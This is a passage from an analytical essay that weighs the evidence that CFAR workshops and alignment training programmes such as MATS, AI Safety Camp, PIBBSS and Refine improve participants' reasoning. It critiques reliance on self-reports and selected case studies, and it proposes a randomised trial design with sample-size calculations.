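The friends' ratings also seem to be unpublished. CFAR asked two friends of each participant to fill in a survey about them before the workshop and again a year later. Keys wrote in his report on the larger survey that he had nearly all of these data and would publish the results after analysing them. They would have been the best available check on flattering self-reports, though a participant's enthusiasm might influence friends too. The reason for not publishing may be innocent, such as a shortage of staff time or too few replies.

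CFAR later planned to measure its results more systematically. In a grant proposal on Open Philanthropy's website, it aimed to have clear metrics within six months and publish them within a year. The metrics were to cover participants' satisfaction, personal effectiveness and efforts to do good, as well as CFAR's reputation and efficiency, but they included no test of how well people reason.

### Counting alumni who changed direction

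In its 2017 impact report, CFAR instead asked whether its alumni were doing more good than they would have done otherwise. It surveyed them and had staff read the answers. An alumnus counted as having an "increase in expected impact" if their current path was high-impact and substantially better than their old one, and if CFAR was responsible for a significant part of the change. Donors could qualify if they had given at least $5,000 more to effective charities than they would have without CFAR.

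Of the 894 alumni, 159 met all three conditions. They included 28 people who had taken concrete steps towards a career in technical AI safety, 15 who had worked or collaborated with the research institute MIRI, and 32 whose main contribution was donations.

About half of the alumni didn't answer, and some of those who did gave too little detail to judge, so the true number could be higher than 159. But the count depends on participants' guesses about what they would have done without CFAR, and on the judgment of staff who wanted the workshops to have worked. What counts as high-impact also depends on CFAR's view of which problems matter, so someone who left cancer research for AI safety could be counted as a success even if they reasoned badly about the choice.

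CFAR also interviewed some of its most successful alumni and wrote private profiles of 22 of them. All 12 who were working directly on AI safety had known about the subject before their first workshop, and for eight of them it was already a major focus. Another finding was that the increase in impact per participant was about 3.3 times as large after AI-focused programmes as after ordinary workshops, but the alumni's earlier interest in AI safety makes this hard to interpret. Those programmes may have been better, or they may have attracted people who were about to enter the field anyway.

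The interviews were also poorly suited to finding failures. CFAR chose 29 people for their impact and then left out five of them because the workshops didn't seem to have affected their path much. CFAR acknowledges that this method would tend to miss people it had led away from more valuable work.

In 2016 CFAR ran a programme meant primarily to make machine learning researchers think more carefully about the effects of AI. According to the report, CFAR found it difficult to assess whether the programme had achieved this. Most of the evidence is about career changes, because they were easier to count than improvements in thinking.

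### Alumni who did alignment research

The most direct evidence about conceptual research comes from the case studies in CFAR (2017). Several are about researchers at MIRI, whose work was mostly theoretical, and describe transfer to tasks less like the lessons than any in the laboratory experiments.

Jessica Taylor, who led one of MIRI's two research agendas, said she used an introspection technique called Focusing when she was stuck on a research question. She would ask herself, "Why do I even think this is possible?" and explore whatever came to mind. Scott Garrabrant, who was mainly responsible for MIRI's work on logical induction (how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims you haven't proved or refuted), used a version of double crux on himself and found a new way to think about a question he was working on. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student working with MIRI, said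 CFAR had improved his research through particular techniques and by getting him to examine how he worked.

These people used the techniques on real problems, without a reminder from an instructor, months or years after learning them. If a trial had found the same in randomly chosen participants, that would be excellent evidence of far transfer.

But CFAR picked these alumni because their careers had gone well. Garrabrant had made progress on some of MIRI's problems before he attended. Nobody can say whether Taylor would have been stuck for longer without Focusing, or whether a walk would have helped as much. People are also more likely to remember the times a technique seemed to work than the times it led nowhere, which is confirmation bias again.

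Taylor estimated that CFAR had made her 15–20% more productive. Nate Soares, MIRI's director at the time, attributed 5–10% of the institute's research output to the personal effectiveness its staff had gained from CFAR. Such estimates are hard even for a neutral observer to make, and Soares wasn't neutral, since MIRI worked closely with CFAR and funded its summer programme for prospective AI safety researchers.

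The case studies are better evidence that CFAR influenced who does alignment research than that it improved how well they do it, because people can usually say more reliably why they took a job than why they had a good idea. Garrabrant decided at the summer programme to join MIRI and finished his PhD in five months instead of a year. Benya Fallenstein, another important MIRI researcher, had hesitated to leave her PhD programme. After a workshop, she used goal factoring in a conversation with a CFAR staff member to work out what bothered her about leaving, and found that she could fix it. Patrick LaVictoire guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from 30% to 60%, though he didn't expect to be well calibrated about this. Bringing in a few good researchers sooner may have been very valuable to a field that had only a handful working full-time, but it isn't evidence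 that the workshops made anyone reason better.

### Why CFAR didn't get further

Salamon wrote her retrospective five years later. She thinks CFAR did real good but made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that would help people with hard problems such as AI risk. She calls her explanations "personal guesswork".

Her main point is that CFAR paid too little attention to whether a class helped anyone make progress on a problem in the outside world. It kept or dropped classes according to whether the staff found them convincing, whether participants liked them and seemed changed by them, and whether the staff liked those changes. Checking for progress on outside problems is slow, and the results are often disappointing. Instructors who skip the check can develop more classes and give participants a better time, so they gradually get more of the attention.

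She had hoped that working on AI risk would keep the teaching honest, because people who badly want to solve a problem should want techniques that work. But finding out whether a technique was helping with AI safety took too long. She could see much sooner whether it persuaded people to take AI risk seriously or consider working at MIRI, and she thinks this shaped what she taught.

Salamon's example is internal double crux, the version Garrabrant used, in which a person holds the conversation with themselves. She based it partly on how mathematicians read a proof. They may accept each step and still go back and forth until they can see why the theorem has to be true. She ran many people through a 90-minute exercise on whether AI risk is real, and gave it a prominent place in the curriculum largely because it often convinced them.

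She now suspects that internal double crux often helped people argue themselves into what they already wanted to believe. A man she calls Bob had burned out doing AI safety work. After a session of the technique, he was no longer very worried about burning out again, went back to the same work, and burned out again about a year later. If she is right, a technique meant to bring out people's doubts sometimes helped people override them. That would have made confirmation bias worse for at least some people, while leaving them feeling that they had reasoned well.

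Bob's story is an anecdote and deserves no more weight than Garrabrant's. Salamon's account of how CFAR chose its classes is better evidence, because she made many of those choices herself and the account doesn't flatter her. It undermines the natural argument that CFAR improved its techniques over about sixty retreats. Repetition improves a course only in the respects its teachers check, and CFAR mostly checked how people reacted to its classes. The forecasting tournaments could check their training against events.

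As a partial exception, she says that programmes supporting MIRI's research were sometimes fruitful, and that a few techniques, such as using Focusing in research, gained standing because they had contributed to concrete progress.

Some people who replied to her were more positive about CFAR. One of them also raised a general problem with debiasing, that two biases can cancel each other out. Suppose a project will take you 30 days and save you 40 days of work next year. You underestimate the time it will take and expect 20 days. You also undervalue distant benefits, so the 40 days seem worth only 25. Since 25 is more than 20, you go ahead, which is the right decision. Then a workshop teaches you to plan realistically. You now expect 30 days of work for a benefit that still seems worth 25, so you drop a worthwhile project. You would do better on a test of planning after the workshop, even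 though your decision got worse.

### Workshops since 2025

CFAR stopped running its regular workshops for some years, then resumed with a pilot in California in November 2025. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) says the price depends on income and is normally $2,000 to $5,000, with refunds for people who decide two weeks later that the workshop wasn't worth it. A second workshop was held near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (2026) announced a third in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October. About two thirds of the content is from the old curriculum.

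CFAR's public accounts of the new workshops don't seem to include any measured change in participants. CFAR says only that the November workshop went "quite well". *What's going on at CFAR?* (Salamon, 2025) reports that participants' favourite activity in the exit survey was taking turns working on a problem of their choice while a partner assisted them. Salamon also thinks the workshop avoided what she had come to dislike about the old ones, where staff tried to do something "to" participants and claimed more authority than they had earned. *More details on CFAR's new workshops* adds that the exit survey also asked people who they had been during the workshop and how this differed from their usual selves, and that they gave coherent answers. These reports are evidence that people had a good time, perhaps an important one, but they don't show whether people reason better.

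Salamon writes that most of CFAR's material "hasn't been verified by RCTs" (randomised controlled trials), and that its staff also believe in acting on intuition. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, one participant guessed that a local group practising the same material might get 20% of the benefit but would miss the emotional connection of the retreat. If that guess is roughly right, most of the benefit comes from something other than the techniques.

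Any new study should also look for harm, because an average can hide it. CFAR advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away or talk to a psychiatrist first. In the comments on the relaunch announcement, Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director, wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending, because he did not trust some of the staff to take proper care of participants. He also said that the problems he had seen did not seem to affect at least 95% of participants. If a workshop greatly helped most people and badly hurt one in fifty, a survey of 135 people would include only two or three of the people it hurt, assuming they were willing to answer.

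In its relaunch announcement, CFAR lists what data to collect as an unsolved puzzle and asks readers for suggestions. It could wait until a workshop has twice as many suitable applicants as places, choose among them at random, and later have all of them write an essay on a question they care about, for graders who don't know who attended. Detecting a between-group effect of 0.3 would take about seven workshops of 25 participants, or 14 if the grades were as noisy as essay grades can be. At three workshops a year, 14 would take nearly five years. The old CFAR had about 1,900 guests, more than enough to fill 14 such workshops.

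## What alignment training programmes measure, and how far the other evidence applies

CFAR's workshops last about four days and cover every part of life. Several other programmes train people for alignment research, often for months, and their staff see much of what participants write. These programmes are well placed to find out whether participants reason better afterwards, but their public reports mostly give the numbers of jobs, papers and satisfied participants.

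### What the programmes counted

MATS, one of the largest alignment training programmes, pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers for a ten-week project. Some participants then continue for another four months. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) covers one round of the main programme, and MATS reported separately on the people who continued. AI Safety Camp, which puts participants into project teams, commissioned an assessment from an outside group, Arb Research, and published a preliminary result.

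Two smaller programmes had more to do with conceptual work. PIBBSS, which brings in scholars from fields such as philosophy, neuroscience and evolutionary biology, reviewed its first summer fellowship, held in 2022. Refine, an incubator at the company Conjecture, tried to produce independent conceptual researchers with radically new agendas.

| Programme | Main result | Out of | Compared with | Was reasoning tested? |
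|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Self-rated research skills rose by 1.3 to 1.9 points out of 10 | 63 participants | Their own earlier ratings | No |
| MATS, 2024 extension | 61% worked full-time on AI safety five months later | 18 who replied, of 36 | Nobody | No |
| AI Safety Camp | One new AI safety researcher per $12,000–30,000 | Money spent | Nobody | No |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | 6 to 10 made interesting progress | 20 fellows | Nobody | No |
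| Refine | None became the kind of researcher it wanted | 5 participants | Its own target | No |

One of the MATS ratings comes close to measuring reasoning. At the start and end of the programme, participants rated their "research taste", meaning how well they could steer their own research, for example by noticing confusion or changing course when a direction was unproductive. The average rose by 1.35 points. But people are poor judges of their own reasoning, as the risk analysts showed, and ten weeks among alignment researchers could make anyone feel more capable. Self-ratings can also understate progress. Some participants rated themselves lower at the end, and Drew and colleagues suggest they may have discovered how much they had been missing.

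Mentors rated the same skills, but only once, halfway through, so their ratings can't show a change. At about the same time, every participant had to write a research plan describing a risk from AI, how research might reduce it, and a project that would help. Ten former participants graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100.

This grading is close to what a study of conceptual reasoning needs. If MATS had also asked for a plan before the programme, removed names and dates, and mixed the earlier and later plans, the same ten graders could have measured improvement. The study would still have lacked an untrained group, but the grades would have been much better evidence than self-ratings.

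MATS also ran seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, probably the part of the programme most like conceptual research. Participants could opt out, and the median participant attended four. About half would have preferred fewer discussions, and MATS decided to make them opt-in for future participants. Nobody had measured whether the discussions improved anyone's thinking, so the decision depended largely on whether people liked them, which is how Salamon says CFAR chose its classes. The decision may still have been sensible, since participants had only ten weeks to finish a project.

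### Who would have become a researcher anyway?

The MATS extension's figure of 61% in full-time AI safety jobs is also uncertain, because it represents 11 of the 18 people who replied. If none of the 18 who didn't reply had such a job, the true figure was 31%, and if all of them did, it was 81%. The same report gives 57% in one place as the share of published projects that a conference accepted, and in another as the share of the whole group who published a peer-reviewed paper. About 75% of the group published anything, so 57% of those would be only 43% of the group.

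Even exact figures would not show how much of the success was due to MATS. It accepted only 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24, and 35% of the alumni it surveyed about stipends said they would have taken part without one. People this capable and motivated might well have entered the field without MATS.

The cost estimate for AI Safety Camp also depends on how many of the new researchers it counts would have entered the field anyway. If half would have, each additional researcher would cost $24,000–60,000 instead of $12,000–30,000. Counting researchers also doesn't measure how well they reason.

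PIBBSS's organisers judged that their fellowship had made a real difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, many of whom had known little about AI risk beforehand. The fellowship therefore plausibly prompted their interest in the subject, but this is not evidence that they reasoned better. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative.

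The fellowship's difficulties are more informative. Fellows struggled to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to current AI systems, partly because they didn't know enough about machine learning, and the organisers say they couldn't teach them enough of it. The fellows had graduate-level research experience or the equivalent, several of them in philosophy. Their difficulty fits Willingham's view that thinking well about a question depends on what you know about it.

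Refine is the only one of these programmes whose organiser reported that it had failed at its main goal. He had set out to create conceptual researchers with their own agendas, judged that none of the five participants had become one, and ended the programme. He also came to doubt that this was the right target. The participants said they had learned a lot, so a satisfaction survey would have made Refine look like a success. But five participants are too few to show that the teaching was ineffective. If each had a one-in-five chance of reaching such a demanding goal, a group of five would contain no successes about a third of the time.

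### A comparison with people who nearly got in

No alignment programme seems to have published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't attend. Most programmes turn away many good applicants, and could make this comparison by looking up what those applicants did afterwards.

Evaluators of a cancer-prevention fellowship run by the US National Cancer Institute have done this. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* explains that they used only applicants who had reached the interview, because they had competitive applications and wanted the same sort of career. *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* (2015) found that 52% of former fellows spent most of their working time on cancer prevention, compared with 15% of the applicants.

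The gap is too large to dismiss, but the fellowship may not have caused all of it. Former fellows were more likely than the comparison group to have a PhD, and the two groups tended to come from different disciplines. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program in training multidisciplinary public* reports that the programme interviews about 20 people a year and accepts 10 to 15, so the comparison group consists mainly of the candidates who impressed the interviewers least.

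A better comparison would look only at applicants just above and just below the cut-off. The last person accepted and the first person rejected are often nearly equal, and small errors in scoring may decide which of them gets the place. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it to estimate what would have happened without the programme. It resembles the racing experiment's comparison of students who played the game just before the case with students who played it just after.

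MATS has much of the data needed to estimate its programme's effect. It reports that about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and that mentors ranked the applicants who reached the last stage. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, also from MATS, links fellows' applications to their later papers. MATS would still need to collect the same outcomes for rejected applicants. Even then, the comparison would measure careers instead of reasoning, and it would not separate the effect of any teaching from the effects of money, mentors and a respected name on a CV.

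### The argument for teaching general habits

Without a test of reasoning from the alignment programmes, the case for teaching general habits to future researchers has to rest on studies of other people. It makes four claims:

1. Training changes a habit, such as looking for evidence against one's own view.
2. People use the habit in a new subject without a reminder.
3. They still use it months or years later.
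4. Using it improves their conceptual research.

Laboratory experiments and randomised classroom trials show that training can change a habit, at least on tests of the error that the training covered. Unannounced tests show whether people use the training without a reminder, and long follow-ups show whether the effect lasts. Both of these kinds of study have had some good results, but the results come from different kinds of training, so we can't simply combine them.

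| Training | Tested without a reminder? | Subject of the test | Longest delay with a clear benefit | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective game | Yes | New | A few days | Make one business decision |
| Statistics course | Yes | New | None, tested as the course ended | Explain sports results |
| Forecasting module | No | New | Months | Predict events |
| Five rules in a philosophy class | No | New examples of the same rules | 16 months | Rate short arguments |
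| Argument-mapping seminar | No | New | None, tested as the course ended | Answer logic questions and write philosophy essays |

No study shows that people who learned a general habit still use it a year later, in a new subject, without a reminder. To achieve this, a week-long course for alignment researchers would have to produce both the long retention seen after the philosophy class, which included a semester of practice, and the unprompted use seen after the detective game.

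No study has tested whether such habits improve conceptual research. The nearest evidence is the essays from the Princeton seminar, where students spent a semester analysing other people's arguments and didn't have to come up with a new idea.

Better habits would plausibly help conceptual researchers, since they get so few corrections from experiments. But a habit that is good for an individual may be less good for a field. Suppose ten researchers are choosing between three approaches to alignment. If all ten weigh the evidence fairly, they may all choose the one that looks slightly better. If several are stubborn, the other approaches will also get a proper trial, and one of those may turn out to be right. New concepts also usually start out muddled, so a researcher who is too good at finding faults could abandon one before it becomes clear. These are reasons to check that training doesn't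 make people give up on good ideas too early, though not reasons to prefer biased researchers.

Even if all four claims are true, the benefit could be small. Suppose a course improves the habit by 0.26 standard deviations, the average for debiasing lessons, and that improving the habit by a whole standard deviation improves research by 0.3. The second number is a guess. The course would then improve research by

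0.26 × 0.3 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations

A trial would need about 2,600 people in each group to detect an effect this small reliably, so nobody is likely to measure it directly. The training might still be worthwhile, because a week is only about 2% of a working year and a slight improvement that lasted a whole career could justify the time.

### When nobody knows the answer

Most reasoning tests have answer keys, but many conceptual questions don't, so a sceptic could argue that the test results are nearly irrelevant to those questions. People learn a rule on a puzzle because they find out at once when they have broken it. Someone who applies the same rule to the nature of deception in AI systems might never find out that they have broken it, and might only become more confident.

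The steps of a conceptual argument often have right and wrong answers even when the question as a whole doesn't. An argument can rely on an unstated assumption, use a word in two senses, or treat test results as representative when they aren't. A person who learns to catch these errors on problems with known answers may catch them elsewhere too. The statistics students, for example, applied a rule they had learned to some questions about sport.

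Researchers could test the reply by giving people an unfamiliar alignment argument with a hidden mistake that experts had agreed on beforehand. They would ask participants only to assess the argument. Including a matching argument without a mistake would show whether training had just made people more critical. The test could also include an old confusion in a new form, such as the puzzle about subtracting infinity from both sides, since people now know how to resolve it. The test would not show whether someone can invent the missing concept, which is often the hardest part of conceptual research.

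### How much room is there to improve?

People who want to do alignment research may already reason unusually well, which would leave a course few errors to correct. Before their workshop, CFAR's participants showed no statistically significant bias on three of the four test items.

But a test that is too easy can create the same impression. MATS used a test of general programming skill to screen some applicants in winter 2023–24, and 40% of those it accepted had perfect scores. Retaking the test couldn't have shown any improvement in those people, though they surely had more to learn about programming. Likewise, someone may do very well on a hidden-rule puzzle and still dismiss objections to a theory they have worked on for years.

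The risk analysts began with less confirmation bias than the students but improved about as much. However, they took the second test in the same session as the lecture, so this shows only that they had room to improve on the test.

Selection also affects the effect size. If everyone's score rises by 3 points, the effect is 0.3 in a group with a standard deviation of 10, but 0.5 in a selected group whose scores are closer together, with a standard deviation of 6. An effect size from an ordinary classroom could therefore be too high or too low for alignment researchers, depending on whether their smaller room for improvement lowers the effect more than their smaller spread of scores raises it.

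### Motivation, contacts and shared words

Training could also help by introducing researchers to collaborators, even if nobody's private reasoning improves. In winter 2023–24, the median MATS participant gained five professional contacts, and PIBBSS reports three to five long-term collaborations from its first fellowship. A good collaborator may find more mistakes in a researcher's argument than a course could teach the researcher to find alone.

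In 2025 MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was increased research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). According to the accompanying analysis, contacts and credentials mattered more than skill. That is true only if you add several answers together, which may count some people more than once, since they could presumably choose more than one answer. The survey was also voluntary and attracted the more engaged and successful alumni. Still, the answers suggest that a programme can help people in several ways at once, which makes career success a poor measure of what they learned.

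Shared vocabulary is the most interesting possibility, because it could partly answer Kahneman's complaint that the world doesn't provide cues. Suppose everyone in a research group has learned double crux. When Maya defends her theory at a meeting, Tom can ask what would change her mind, so she doesn't need to remember the technique unprompted. If this works, training whole teams would make more sense than training individuals whose colleagues have never heard of the technique.

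A shared vocabulary could also lead people in a group to trust one another's conclusions more than they should, because they all say that they have "looked for cruxes". Tom's question may get Maya to name an objection without taking it seriously. Similarly, the appeal to social norms changed what people read but did not clearly change how they judged it.

A funder might reasonably pay for motivation and contacts if the programmes provide them. But a week spent learning to program or discussing research over dinner could provide them too. If they are the main benefits, many other activities could replace the reasoning lessons.

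### A trial that alignment programmes could run

A useful trial would randomise access to a short reasoning course instead of places in a fellowship. Mentors at MATS choose the people they work with, and the organisers believe most of the programme's impact comes from the most promising participants, so they won't want to allocate places by lottery. A course can be open to everyone who wants it, with only the order in which people take it decided at random.

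Each person who signs up would take two courses, six months apart. One teaches reasoning habits, with plenty of practice and personal feedback. The other is equally long and sociable but teaches something else useful, such as programming. Half the participants, chosen at random, take the reasoning course first, and the other half take the programming course first. Nobody misses out, and both groups get the same boost to their motivation and a similar chance to make contacts. It would work like this:

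1. Before the random assignment, everyone writes a short analysis of an open question in alignment.
2. Each group takes its first course.
3. Five months later, a research organisation that has nothing to do with either course offers everyone a paid job, which is to assess an unpublished alignment argument in writing.
4. Graders who don't know who wrote the analyses, or which course the writers took, mark both sets.
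5. The groups then take the other course.

When people sign up, they should agree that researchers may study some of their later work without saying when. This way they consent to the test without knowing when it will happen. The test also has to take place before the groups swap courses, so this design can't measure retention beyond about six months. Testing people after a year would require a longer wait before the swap.

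Before grading, somebody would have to replace the reasoning course's special terms, such as "crux", with ordinary words in the analyses so that graders couldn't use them to guess who took the course. The main score shouldn't reward people for following the steps the course taught, since they might do so without reaching better conclusions. Graders could score the overall quality of each analysis and then, separately, the qualities that MATS includes in research taste, such as knowing which assumptions to question and when to give up on a line of research. Graders will disagree about some analyses, and MATS itself calls defining good alignment research "very complicated", so the organisers should publish the marking scheme and the planned comparison before they see any results.

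The number of people required depends mostly on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect d at the usual threshold, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Noisy grades also increase the number. If half of the variation in one grader's marks reflects real differences in quality, averaging two graders' marks raises that share to two thirds, provided the graders' errors are independent.

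| True effect (d) | Perfect grading | Average of two graders | One grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25 per group | 37 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 63 | 94 | 126 |
| 0.26 | 232 | 348 | 464 |

A single intake of a programme such as MATS is big enough to test the claim that the course transforms the way people reason. That claim implies an effect of around 0.8, which a trial could detect with 37 people in each group and two graders. A trial that small can't reliably test for a modest effect. Even with perfect grading and 25 people in each group, a result of exactly zero would be compatible with a true effect of 0.5.

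A trial that could detect an effect of 0.26 would be much larger, with 348 people in each group before adjusting for scores on the first analysis. If scores on the two analyses correlate at 0.5, that adjustment removes a quarter of the variation in the second score and reduces each group to 261. If a fifth of the participants don't complete the second analysis, the trial has to start with about 330 in each group. That is more than any one round of a fellowship admits, but about 600 applicants reached the last stage of the summer 2026 round of MATS. If half of them wanted a free course, a little over two such rounds would supply enough people.

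Grading would be the main extra expense after the courses. If 660 participants each wrote two analyses, and two graders each spent half an hour on every analysis, grading would take at most 1,320 hours. At an assumed rate of $50 an hour, that would cost $66,000, which is about the cost of producing two to six new researchers by AI Safety Camp's preliminary estimate.

The trial wouldn't delay any fellowship, and the first results could arrive within a year of the first course. This matters because some alignment researchers expect very powerful AI within a few years and may feel they can't wait for the results. A programme that runs untested lessons for the same year will spend much of what the trial would cost and still won't know whether the lessons work.

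A more serious objection is that the average may be the wrong thing to measure. If a handful of people produce most of the important ideas, a course could be valuable even if it helps only them. The trial could also compare how many people in each group write an outstanding analysis. If training raised this share from 10% to 20%, about 200 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A smaller improvement among the very best researchers would probably go undetected.

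An effect of 0.26 may also be too optimistic. It comes mostly from tests of biases that students had just studied, whereas this trial would measure unprompted reasoning in a new subject five months later. If the true effect were 0.13, even perfect grading would require about 930 people in each group. The planned trial could miss an effect that small. But if it showed no difference between the groups, an effect on the graded analyses larger than about 0.18 would be unlikely, and it would be unreasonable to keep promising a large improvement from that course.
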